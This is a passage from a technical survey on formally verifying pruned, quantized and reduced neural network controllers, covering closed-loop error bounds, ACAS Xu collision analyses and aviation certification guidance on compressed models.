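The main example is a rocket that has to land gently. Its state is its height and speed of descent, and a network sets the thrust. At each step, the height falls by 0.001 times the speed, and the speed falls by 0.1 times the thrust. In the L1 norm, this gives ‖A‖ = 1.001 and ‖B‖ = 0.1. Habeeb and colleagues also test an altered system in which height and speed each shrink by a fifth at every step, which lowers ‖A‖ to 0.801.

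With L = 1 and ε = 2, each step adds up to 0.2 to the distance in both systems. The factor h is 1.101 for the first and 0.901 for the second:

| Steps | Bound with ‖A‖ = 1.001 | Bound with ‖A‖ = 0.801 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 241 | 2.01 |
| 100 | about 30,000 | 2.02 |

The conformance check covered heights from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 40, so no two states in the checked region are more than 100 apart. The first bound passes 100 after 41 steps, so it is useless from then on. By then, a rocket descending at a speed of 40 has covered less than 2 of its 60 units of height.

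More precise compression doesn't help much. Making ε a thousand times smaller makes the bound a thousand times smaller too, but the bound still passes 100 only 72 steps later.

The second bound stays small because the altered system is strongly damped. Its height would fall by a fifth at every step whatever the engine did, which is unrealistic for a rocket. For a system that doesn't settle without a controller, such as an upright pendulum, ‖A‖ is at least 1 in every norm of this kind, so h is above 1 for any positive L and the bound grows without limit.

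### Why the bound is loose

The formula depends on the size of the controller's reaction but not on its direction. In the one-number example, h is 1.5 for both pairs of controllers, so both have a bound of 11.3 after ten steps. The true gap equals this bound for the pair that pushes the state away from zero, but is only about 0.2 for the pair that pulls the state back.

For linear controllers, an engineer can account for direction by using the norm of the matrix A + BW in place of h. For the pair that pulls back, this norm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the bound levels off at the true value of 0.2. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so the same calculation would have to cover every piece that the loop might visit. Habeeb and colleagues leave tighter bounds to future work because they aim to carry safety proofs over from one version of a controller to the next. If every state that f's loop can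 reach in k steps is at least 4 from the unsafe region, a bound of 3.20 is enough to prove g's loop safe for those steps.

The bound also holds only while both loops stay inside X. The simulated rockets started at a height of 60 and a speed of 40, a corner of the checked region, so any increase in speed would have taken them outside it.

### Checking conformance with two inputs

To check conformance, Habeeb and colleagues merge f and g into a larger network. Unlike the joined network described earlier, it takes x and x′ as separate inputs. Its outputs are the distance between the inputs and the distance between f(x) and g(x′). Both are L1 distances, which ReLU neurons can compute exactly because

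|a − b| = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

A reachability tool then searches for a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by at least L times the distance between the inputs, plus ε. If it proves that no such pair exists, f and g are conformant. The merged network has twice as many inputs as f, so for a controller with five inputs, the tool must search over ten.

The experiments used five rocket controllers with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons. When a pair was not conformant, the tool usually found a counterexample within seconds. Proofs took longer, and the time increased with network size but hardly depended on L and ε. The team also checked eight pairs of networks from VCAS, a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. Each network has three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 neurons and nine outputs, and each check took less than a second.

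None of these networks was a compressed version of another. The rocket controllers came from separate training runs, and the VCAS pairs combined different networks from the benchmark. Habeeb and colleagues also changed every weight and bias in a tiny network by a fixed amount, up or down at random. The ε required at L = 1 rose steeply with that amount. The test with changes of 0.0001 is the closest of these to quantization, because cutting weights to four decimal places changes them by a similar amount.

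In simulations, the distance between the two loops was always below the bound, usually far below it, especially when h was greater than 1. However, each comparison started from a single state, so other starting states may lead to larger distances.

Habeeb and colleagues conclude from their tests that the smallest possible L gives the tightest bound. This can't be true in general, because the bound after one step is ‖B‖ε, which doesn't depend on L, and lowering L can require a larger ε. For the one-number controllers with inputs between −1 and 1, L = 0.5 allows ε = 0.1, but L = 0.1 requires ε = 0.9. After three steps, the bounds are 0.475 and 2.98 respectively. The smaller L gives the lower bound only from the eleventh step onward, by which point both bounds are far above 2, the largest possible distance between two such inputs.

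The growth bound also doesn't suit controllers that choose from a list of actions, such as collision-avoidance systems that issue the advisory with the best score. Suppose a car's controller either brakes at 3 m/s² or accelerates at 2 m/s². Two almost identical inputs on either side of the switching point lead to outputs 5 m/s² apart, so ε has to be at least 5, even if g is an exact copy of f.

### Using a small controller to verify a large one

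A verification tool can avoid the growth formula by following only one loop. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction*, use a reduced network g to compute a reachable set for the loop with the original controller f. At each sampling time, their algorithm

1. takes a set that contains every state f's loop could be in,
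2. computes all the commands that g could give in those states,
3. widens this set of commands to allow for the difference between f and g,
4. computes all the states the system could reach before the next sampling time.

In the second and third steps, f and g receive the same state, so an ordinary proven bound ε is enough, without L, as long as X covers every input the controller could receive. The tool uses f only once, to compute ε beforehand.

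The example is a car whose cruise control must keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes. The network f, which sets the car's acceleration, has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The reduced network g has two hidden layers of 5 neurons, which cuts the number of weights and biases from 1,821 to 66, and its output differs from f's by at most ε = 1.0234. The car starts 83 to 86 m behind the other, travelling at about 30 m/s, and the required distance at that speed is 52 m. Computing the reachable set over the next three seconds (300 control steps) took 12.355 seconds with f and 1.099 seconds with g.

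An ε of about 1 m/s² is large for a car, as the braking command in this test is only 2 m/s². An error in acceleration takes time to affect the distance. By a rough estimate, a constant error of 1.0234 m/s² would shift the car's position by 3.3 m in three seconds if the controller didn't react. It would also add 2.6 m/s to the car's speed, which raises the required distance by another 3.6 m.

The third step of the printed algorithm contains a mistake. It widens the set of commands by ε/2, but it should widen it by ε, because Xiang and Shao define the error ε as the largest difference between f(x) and g(x). For example, if g always returns 0 and f always returns 1, then ε is 1, and widening g's output by 0.5 doesn't reach f's output. The smaller margin isn't safe in general, even though the set computed with g encloses the one computed with f in their plot. Correcting the mistake would widen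 the reachable set but should barely change the computing time.

This method is useful when the car runs f. If the car runs g, a tool can analyze g's loop directly, without ε. *Accelerating Safety Verification of Neural Network Dynamical Systems Using Assured Compressed Models* (Shao, Wang and Xiang, 2023) applies the same idea to networks that model the physical system itself, with magnetic levitation as the example.

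### Choosing the rounding error in advance

A quantized controller runs the rounded network g, but most closed-loop tools assume exact arithmetic and can analyze only the original network f. Harikishan's thesis at the Indian Statistical Institute, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (2024), presents Nexus, a tool that handles this in two phases. It first proves that f's loop stays safe even if every command is off by up to a chosen ε. It then generates fixed-point code for g whose output is guaranteed to stay within ε of f's. The compression must therefore meet an ε set in advance, whereas the methods in earlier sections measure ε after compression.

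The first phase uses an existing tool, POLAR-Express, to describe the controller's output by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. Nexus widens that interval by ε on both sides at every control step. Like the symbolic bounds in differential verification, the polynomial lets terms in x cancel, which preserves the controller's correction. In the one-number example with f(x) = −0.5x and x between −1 and 1, the next state is 0.5x plus a rounding error of up to 0.1, so it lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. Adding separate intervals for x and f(x) would instead widen the range by a factor of 1.5, the same as the growth bound.

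The second phase uses a quantizer called Aster. If the chip cuts off the remaining digits, a fixed-point number with n binary places has a rounding error of at most 2⁻ⁿ. That is about 0.004 for 8 places and 0.000015 for 16. For each layer, Aster estimates how much the errors from earlier layers can grow and adds the new errors from that layer. It then solves a mixed-integer linear program to find the fewest bits that keep the total error within ε and prevent overflow. Both conditions have to hold only for the range of states computed in the first phase.

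One example is a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. Its four state variables have to stay between −0.2 and 0.2 for one second, or 20 control steps, with ε = 0.00001. Nexus proved that they do and generated code that takes 14 clock cycles per decision. The input file printed in the thesis lists the third variable's upper limit twice and omits the fourth's, but the computed range for the fourth variable ends at 0.02, so the proof still covers the missing limit.

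The generated code uses values of 27 to 33 bits, so it saves almost no memory compared with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Its advantage is that the chip doesn't need floating-point hardware.

Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, in *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, report the results for 12 controllers with up to 20,800 parameters:

| Controllers | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 |
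|---|---|---|
| Four pendulums; cruise control with 3 hidden layers | safe, code generated | safe, code generated |
| Car climbing a steep hill | reported unsafe | safe, code generated |
| Cruise control with 5 hidden layers | safe, no code | safe, code generated |
| Cruise control with 7 hidden layers | safe, no code | safe, no code |
| Cruise control with 10 hidden layers; unicycle model of a car | analysis failed | analysis failed |
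| Airplane; cart with a rotating weight | reported unsafe | reported unsafe |

The car on the hill has a weak engine and must first roll backward to gain momentum. It has to reach a given position within 95 steps, so errors have a long time to build up. According to the thesis, adding ε at every step widened the reachable set until it no longer met the requirement. Since that set is an over-approximation, the result doesn't prove that a controller with an error of 0.001 would fail.

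For the cruise controller with five layers, Nexus generated code for the stricter tolerance of 0.00001 but not for the looser one of 0.001. It started with 32 binary places for the stricter tolerance and 20 for the looser one, and 20 were apparently too few for a network of this depth. Code that meets the stricter tolerance also meets the looser one, so the same code would serve for both.

### Safety without a time limit

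*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) proves safety for an unlimited time, whereas Nexus proves it for a fixed number of steps. The paper begins with a control rule that rounding can make unsafe. A robot that can't move backward travels along a corridor toward an obstacle at distance p, and it chooses its speed v once per control cycle of length T. In exact arithmetic, any speed that satisfies p − Tv ≥ 0 is safe, because the robot can't hit the obstacle before it chooses again.

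Now suppose the actual speed can differ from the chosen one by up to 0.01 m/s and T is one second. When the robot reaches the obstacle, it chooses v = 0, but the error can still move it forward. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the robot cannot regain lost distance, however small the error is. A robot that stops 10 cm away can creep forward 1 cm per cycle and touch the obstacle after ten cycles.

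The robot needs to be able to back up. It can then choose any speed for which p − T(v + 0.01) ≥ 0. At the obstacle it chooses −0.01 m/s or less, and even the worst error leaves it at p = 0 or farther away. Teuber and colleagues treat such problems as a game in which one player chooses the commands and an opponent chooses the errors. A rule is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. If a rule isn't robust, no network that follows it is guaranteed to be safe on a real chip.

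For a robust rule, a verifier checks a single step of the network f. In the robot's case, it has to prove that

p − T(f(p) + e) ≥ 0

for every p ≥ 0 in the operating range and every error e up to the limit. Each safe state then leads to another safe state, so the system stays safe however long it runs. A quantizer called Daisy generates fixed-point code whose error stays within the limit.

When Teuber and colleagues applied this to cruise control, they found that an existing rule for continuous acceleration was not robust to output errors, although earlier work had proved it safe in exact arithmetic. They changed the rule and proved the network safe as long as its output errors stay bounded. For VCAS, they found that the original rule had limited robustness.

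This approach requires someone to find a rule that keeps the system safe and to prove that it does so for a model of the physical system. In return, errors don't add up from step to step, because the proof concerns the set of safe states instead of the distance between f's path and g's, which can grow large without violating the guarantee. Zenati (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems*, makes a related criticism of methods that prove only that a system stays within limits, since they usually don't measure how far its performance can fall short of a reference controller's. For example, a robot that always backs away from the obstacle is safe but doesn't complete its task.

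## Aircraft collision avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu networks, which earlier sections used as a benchmark, are themselves a compressed version of a large lookup table. ACAS X is a system under development for preventing mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is its variant for drones. Its designers scored each possible maneuver in advance for a huge number of situations and stored the scores in a table. The table takes up about 2 GB, which is too much for practical flight computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it. Together, the networks need less than 3 MB.

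### From a table to 45 networks

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) describe ACAS Xu as a system that receives data once a second about the drone, called the ownship, and a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and then issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary, a weak left or right turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn changes it by 3 degrees per second.

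Seven quantities determine the advisory: the distance between the aircraft, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. There is a separate network for each combination of the last two. With nine time values from 0 to 100 seconds and five possible previous advisories, that makes 45 networks. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns a score for each advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 13,305 weights and biases in total, so all 45 need about 2.4 MB at 32 bits per number.

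The networks don't reproduce the table perfectly. Jia and Rinard (2021) report in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* that the original training method penalized an error more heavily if it changed the advisory. They couldn't obtain the original table for regulatory reasons, so they generated a similar one with 860,672 entries and trained two networks on it. The smaller network chose the table's advisory for 96.9 percent of the entries. The larger one did so for 98.5 percent and chose a different advisory for the remaining entries, about 12,600.

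An engineer who prunes or quantizes an ACAS Xu network is therefore compressing the table a second time. A bound on the distance between f and g doesn't include the distance between f and the table.

### Using a small network to prove a large one safe

One of the standard safety properties for these networks, φ₃, applies when the intruder is straight ahead and moving toward the ownship. The network must then command a turn, so an output is unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the best score.

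Suppose f and g differ by at most ε on the inputs that the property covers. Wherever f's output is unsafe, g's output is within ε of the unsafe region. A tool can therefore enlarge the unsafe region to include every output within ε of it. If all of g's outputs on these inputs are outside the enlarged region, f is safe on them.

For φ₃, with ε measured in L∞, the margin rule requires g to score some turn better than clear of conflict by more than 2ε at every input. If g's output enters the enlarged region, f may be safe or unsafe, so the tool has to check f itself.

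Xiang and Shao tested this on 27 of the 45 networks. For each, they trained a network g with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, which has only 225 weights and biases. They computed ε from the joined network and then checked φ₃ on both g and f. Grouping and adding up their results gives:

| Result from g | Result from f | Networks | ε | Seconds for g | Seconds for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 18 | 0.0013–0.0254 | 7 | 446 |
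| uncertain | safe | 6 | 0.0369–0.1838 | 4 | 1,783 |
| uncertain | unsafe | 3 | 0.0018–0.0067 | 2 | 9 |
| All | | 27 | | 13 | 2,238 |

Checking the compressed networks took 13 seconds, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But the nine uncertain cases still require checking the original networks, which adds 1,792 seconds and brings the total to 1,805. The saving is only 19 percent because the networks that the method settled, though two thirds of the total, accounted for only a fifth of the original computing time.

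Six safe networks stayed uncertain because ε was too large. An ε of 0.1838 in L∞ would require a lead of 0.37, more than a third of the scores' range. A better-trained g might have settled these cases. For the three unsafe networks, no g could have produced a safety proof, however small ε was. Running f on the inputs where g entered the enlarged region might have found the violation immediately, but this would have saved little time because checking these three originals took only 9 seconds.

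The 19 percent also leaves out the time to compute ε, which Xiang and Shao don't report. An exact analysis of the joined network over the same inputs would probably take at least as long as analyzing f alone, which would eliminate the saving for a single property. An approximate analysis can be faster, but it gives a larger ε and so leaves more cases uncertain. The method makes more sense if an engineer computes ε once for a large input region and uses it for many properties.

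As in the cruise control example, all of this helps only if the drone runs f, since an engineer can check g directly.

### Rounding the inputs instead of the weights

Jia and Rinard avoid most of the difficulty of verification by rounding the network's inputs. This is also called quantization, but it differs from the compression discussed so far. For example, if f(x) = 1.94x, quantizing the weight in steps of 0.1 gives 1.9x, which changes smoothly with x and equals 6.08 at x = 3.2. Rounding the input to a whole number keeps the weight at 1.94 and returns 1.94 · 3 = 5.82 for every x between 2.5 and 3.5. Input rounding doesn't reduce the memory the network takes up, but it limits the number of different inputs the network can receive.

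A tool can then verify a property by running the network on every rounded input that the property covers. Jia and Rinard used the points of their lookup table as the grid. They tested φ₉, which requires a strong left turn in one situation and usually takes verifiers longer than the other standard properties. Only 60 grid points fall within its conditions, and running either network on all of them took 0.002 seconds. Without rounding the inputs, ReluVal, the verifier for single networks described earlier, took 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger one. Running the larger network on all 860,672 grid points, which is enough to check any property of this kind, took 0.9 seconds.

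The check is exact, and it can include the real chip's rounding errors if the engineer runs it on that chip. It also works for any type of network because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. But the drone must also round its inputs in flight, because the proof covers only the network with rounded inputs. This input rounding adds about 2 percent to the running time.

Rounding also makes the advice coarser. The grid has 41 values for each angle, 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change a direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 56,000 ft, the grid's maximum distance, that shifts the intruder's apparent position by about 4,400 ft. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because earlier simulations found that looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advice.

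The same approach would make the worst-case output difference D easy to compute. If f and g both receive rounded inputs, an engineer can run them on every grid point and keep the largest difference. This gives D exactly, whether g comes from pruning, quantization or distillation. At the speeds Jia and Rinard measured, it would take less than two seconds. Like dividing the input set into small boxes, the method becomes impractical when the networks have many inputs.

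### Working backward from a collision

Properties such as φ₃ and φ₉ concern a single advisory. Bak and Tran analyzed the closed loop of networks and aircraft to find out whether the whole system prevents collisions.

The assumptions favor the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly. A real system would also have to cope with late reactions and intruders that turn, so it should at least be safe under these easier conditions.

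The method starts from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 ft apart. It then works backward in time:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells. Each cell covers a range of positions, headings and speeds, together with one last advisory.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. An intruder flying east at 800 ft/s, for example, was 800 ft farther west.
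3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the system would have issued the advisory that leads into the cell.
4. Repeat this from the remaining states, until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart.

The system becomes active at 60,760 ft, so encounters that start farther away should be safe. If the search runs out of earlier states in every cell, no such encounter can end in a collision. If the search gets past that distance, it has found an encounter that starts farther away and ends in a collision.

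Suppose nine grid states cover the possible positions one second earlier, and the required advisory is a strong left turn. If the networks would give that advisory in eight of them, the search continues from those eight and drops the ninth. Many branches end this way after a few steps. A forward search would have to start from every possible encounter at a distance of 10 nautical miles, most of which never come close to a collision.

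Step 3 rounds the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, while Jia and Rinard round the distance and angles that the network receives. Here too, a proof holds only if the system does the same rounding in flight.

Bak and Tran replayed each candidate collision in the original system, so the collisions they report don't depend on rounding. If a candidate didn't lead to a collision there, they made the grid finer and searched again. They prove that this process always ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

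### Collisions in the original system

Bak and Tran began with a coarse grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, which divides the possible collisions into 1,267,200 cells. They expected to refine the grid later, but the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed collisions in the original system.

In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, though the networks would probably need to be retrained.

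They find another case more worrying, in which the intruder is catching up from behind and the ownship is already moving out of its path. The system then commands a turn that takes the ownship back into the path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The usual evaluation compares total near-collisions with and without the system across many simulations. It can miss this problem because a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still scores well.

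A third collision occurs with an intruder flying at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean straight behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

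They also looked for conditions under which the system is safe. With a finer grid and an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, they proved that the rounded system has no collisions. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. But these speeds are close to the speed of sound, and few drones fly that fast. When they tried 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they found another collision in the original system, at 964 ft/s.

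Another gap in the safety proof is that it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying toward each other, each at 1,200 ft/s, would cross the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so in principle they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets would cover the time between checks. The gap doesn't affect the collisions they found.

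An earlier project had proved Horizontal CAS safe. That system is a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and two fixed speeds. Its proof method searched forward, did not round the inputs and took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the same two speeds in 61 seconds on their server, or about two processor hours. The times aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier method can also allow for sensor errors and delayed reactions.

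### What random simulation missed

Developers originally tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters with realistic maneuvers and noisy sensors. About one in 10,000 ended in a near-collision, but that rate doesn't show whether the noise or the system caused the near-collisions.

Bak and Tran ran the same number of simulations, 1.5 million, under their own assumptions, with starting conditions spread evenly over the whole operating range. They repeated this batch 100 times for aircraft flying at the same altitude and 100 times for aircraft with converging altitudes. At the same altitude, each batch averaged about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. With converging altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in all 150 million simulations.

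Simulation could therefore have revealed that the system was unsafe, but it gave a misleading picture of when it was unsafe. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, the intruder averaged 998 ft/s in simulated collisions and the ownship averaged 133 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two, but the figures are clear.) No ownship in these collisions flew faster than 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 882 ft/s. When the altitudes were converging, the fastest ownship in a simulated collision flew at 343 ft/s, compared with 964 ft/s in the backward search.

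An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe for any ownship flying faster than 500 ft/s. The extreme cases are very rare when encounters are spread evenly, but a drone that regularly flies the same route could meet one far more often.

### A faithful copy of an unsafe system

These collisions show that a small output difference from the original networks does not guarantee safety. Suppose an engineer proves that each compressed network g stays within ε of its original f in L∞. If the original's chosen advisory leads every other by more than 2ε at each step of a collision that Bak and Tran found, the compressed networks issue the same advisories, so the aircraft fly the same paths and collide. For such a collision, a smaller ε only makes it more certain that the compressed system repeats the original's mistake.

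The results also don't show whether the first compression, from the table to the networks, caused the collisions. Bak and Tran tested only the networks. The collision in which the ownship is too slow may come from the design's limited range, so the table could have the same problem. The turn back into the intruder's path could be an error in the table or one introduced by the networks. Comparing the table's advisories with the networks' at each step of these encounters would show where the errors began, but it requires the original table. The networks also come from an early prototype, so later versions of ACAS Xu may not have these faults.

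Proving a property for one network doesn't guarantee that the loop is safe either. When a fast intruder approached the slow ownship, the system commanded a turn as soon as it could, which is the kind of behavior φ₃ requires, but the aircraft still collided. The property also doesn't apply when the intruder comes from behind.

A network can also violate φ₃ without putting anyone in danger. The three unsafe networks in Xiang and Shao's test are used only when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft won't reach the same altitude for about a minute or more. Waiting before commanding a turn may be reasonable at that point.

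For a loop with so few inputs, it may be easier to check the compressed system from scratch than to transfer a proof from the original. Bak and Tran's method only requires running the networks, so it works the same way on pruned networks or networks that use integer arithmetic. It would test whether the aircraft collide, which is what matters most.

### What aviation guidance requires after compression

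The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly mentions pruning and quantization in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It expects developers applying for approval to document any such change made after training and assess its effect on the model's behavior or performance. They must do this during the model's training and validation phase, so that later verification covers the compressed version.

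The paper is stricter about changes made later, when the developer prepares the model for its final hardware. These changes must not affect the model's behavior, except for output differences between the two versions that fall within tolerances the developer has set in advance. EASA lists choosing a fixed-point number format as one possible change at this stage. If a change does affect behavior, the developer has to go back and treat it as part of training and validation.

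These tolerances play the same role as ε in this report, but EASA doesn't prescribe a norm, a set of inputs or a value for the tolerance. A developer could therefore limit the average difference over a test set, or the largest difference over a whole region of inputs.

EASA also requires the developer to list the properties the model should keep and verify that the changes have not harmed them, which takes more than comparing test scores. According to the paper, this will probably require special methods, such as formal verification. Elsewhere, the paper gives a weaker check as an example of suitable evidence: running both versions on the same test data and getting the same results. The two networks in the hidden-neuron example would pass that check, since their outputs were identical at all eleven test points. In its discussion of robustness, the paper calls formal methods promising but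 notes that they seem limited to local evaluations so far.

Issue 02 is not binding, and its foreword calls it a first set of objectives, not yet definitive guidance. EASA (2026) has since proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without a human present, and accepted comments on it until August 12. EASA also published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, according to its summary for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

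The standards organizations EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (United States) are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 or ARP6983. Their slide presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labeled data and stop learning before they enter service. It will exclude functions that need a higher assurance level than C, the middle of the five levels used for aircraft software. The slides don't mention pruning or quantization.

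A first vote on the draft standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the organizations then aimed to publish it in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. The supporting information and examples of how to apply the standard are due in June 2027.

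## Choosing, repairing and re-checking a compressed network

Under EASA's guidance, a developer whose compressed network misses its tolerances has to go back to training and validation. The developer can then compress less, build the error limit into the compression, retrain g to bring it closer to f, or use f instead of g for inputs where their outputs might differ. The developer must check g again after any change to it.

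### Adding bits until a verifier finds no disagreement

*CEG4N* gives each layer its own number of bits and looks for the smallest numbers that leave f's decisions unchanged. It starts from a short list of sample inputs and repeats a loop:

1. Search for the lowest number of bits, added up over the layers, at which f and g choose the same class on every input in the list.
2. Give this g to a verifier, which checks Top-1 equivalence in a box around one sample from each class.
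3. If the verifier finds a disagreement, add that input to the list and return to step 1.
4. If it proves that there is none, accept g.

A genetic algorithm searches for the number of bits to use in each layer, from 2 to 52. If g still disagrees with f at 52 bits in every layer, the method stops without a solution. Verifying a network is slower than running it on a list of inputs, so the method only verifies candidates that have already passed the test on those inputs.

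For example, suppose f scores class A at 0.65 and class B at x, so it outputs B when x is above 0.65. Compression rounds only the number 0.65. The boxes are [0.2, 0.6] and [0.8, 1], and the list starts with the inputs 0.4 and 0.9. Rounding to one binary place turns 0.65 into 0.5, and g outputs the same class as f on both inputs. The verifier then finds x = 0.55, where g outputs B and f outputs A. After 0.55 is added to the list, the search needs two binary places, which turn 0.65 into 0.75. The outputs of f and g then match throughout both boxes, so the loop accepts g. They still differ between 0.65 and 0.75, which is outside the boxes.

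*CEG4N* quantized five ACAS Xu networks to between 5 and 14 bits per layer. The smallest quantized network would need about 12.5 kB instead of 53 kB, if the memory can pack these bit widths without gaps. The search counts one bit in the first layer, which has 300 weights and biases, the same as one bit in a hidden layer with 2,550, so it doesn't directly minimize memory.

The original data for ACAS Xu are not public, so the accuracy figures come from smaller networks. GPFQ, the method used for comparison, rounds the weights one neuron at a time:

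| Network | Original accuracy | *CEG4N* | GPFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 93.3% | 83.3% | 23.3% |
| Wheat seeds, 2 neurons | 88.1% | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| Wheat seeds, 15 neurons | 90.0% | 85.7% | 40.5% |
| MNIST, smaller | 92.0% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, larger | 93.7% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The *CEG4N* networks all passed their equivalence checks, but accuracy still fell by up to 10 points because the proofs cover only one box of inputs per class. For MNIST, the proofs also let at most 10 of the 784 pixels vary, and the verifier ran out of time when all of them could. In every run that finished, the first candidate passed, so the experiments never used the step that adds a counterexample and searches again.

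The 2023 successor, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* by Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues, added ε-equivalence as an alternative to Top-1 equivalence and NNEquiv as a second verifier. It also tested deeper networks and reported up to 163 percent better accuracy than other methods. An improvement that large is possible only if the other method scored 38 percent or less, so it reflects that method's failure more than how close g is to f.

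### Using a more precise network when g is unsure

In the example above, g's answer differs from f's only when g's scores are close. For inputs between 0.65 and 0.75, g scores A at 0.75 and B at x, so its lead is below 0.1. A device can therefore accept g's answer whenever the lead is at least 0.1 and run f otherwise. It would run f on 20 percent of the inputs in [0, 1]. If g takes a quarter as much computation as f, the device would use an average of 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 of f's computation. The margin rule with ε = 0.1 would require a lead of more than 0.2, so the device would run f on 40 percent of the inputs.

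Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, compute such a limit for all possible inputs. Their tool, CoMPAQt, uses a mixed-integer linear program to bound how confident g can be when its answer differs from f's. When g's confidence on an input is too low, the device tries a version with more bits. The final answer always matches f's, and the method used on average 3.8 times less computation than f. Ordinary quantized networks used another 1.4 times less but didn't match f on every test input.

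This saves computing time and power, but not memory, because the device must store the more precise networks too. For very small devices, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose a group of low-precision networks instead. If none of them is confident enough, the device returns an answer with a warning that it may differ from f's. This version agreed with f on 99.994 percent of the test inputs.

In the ACAS Xu case study, the first version reproduced the original's flight paths exactly, while ordinary quantized networks deviated by 65.83 miles. If every advisory is the same, the two loops can't diverge, so a growth bound is unnecessary.

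### Removing neurons with an allowance for the error

Another approach is to record the possible error during compression. Suppose a neuron's output always lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer multiplies it by 2, so it contributes between 1.8 and 2.2. Plain pruning would lose this contribution. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) instead remove the neuron and add the whole interval [1.8, 2.2] to the next neuron's bias, following earlier work by Ladner and Althoff. For each input, the reduced network returns a set of outputs that always contains f's output.

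The method scores each neuron by multiplying the width of its range by the sum of the absolute weights leading out of it. In the example, this gives 0.2 · 2 = 0.4. It removes every neuron whose score is at or below a chosen limit ρ, so the widths of the intervals added to the next layer sum to at most ρ times the number of neurons removed. A neuron that always outputs 100 has a score of zero, and removing it this way adds no error, although pruning it in the usual way could ruin the network.

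This compression reduced a network that classifies small color images from 62,464 neurons to 3,295 when each pixel could change by 0.001, and to 3,812 when each could change by 0.01. Zhang and Xu report a reduction of 90 percent in each layer, but the last hidden layer shrank only from 512 neurons to 269 in the 0.01 case.

The reduced network is used to verify f faster, not to replace it on a device. The neurons' ranges depend on the input set, so every image needs its own reduced network. To get a deployable network, an engineer could compute the ranges for the whole operating region and add the midpoint of each interval, here 2.0, as an ordinary bias. The next neuron's sum would then be off by at most 0.2, and a tool could propagate that error to the output. The ranges would be wider, though, so fewer neurons could probably be removed.

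### Merging neurons that do the same work

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) merges neurons instead of removing them. Suppose two neurons always output the same value v. In the next layer, one neuron has weights of 1 and 3 on these inputs, and another has weights of 2 and 2. Both receive 4v, so if their biases and activation functions match, they also output the same value. Each pair can be merged into one neuron without changing the network's output. The connection between the two merged neurons has a weight of 4.

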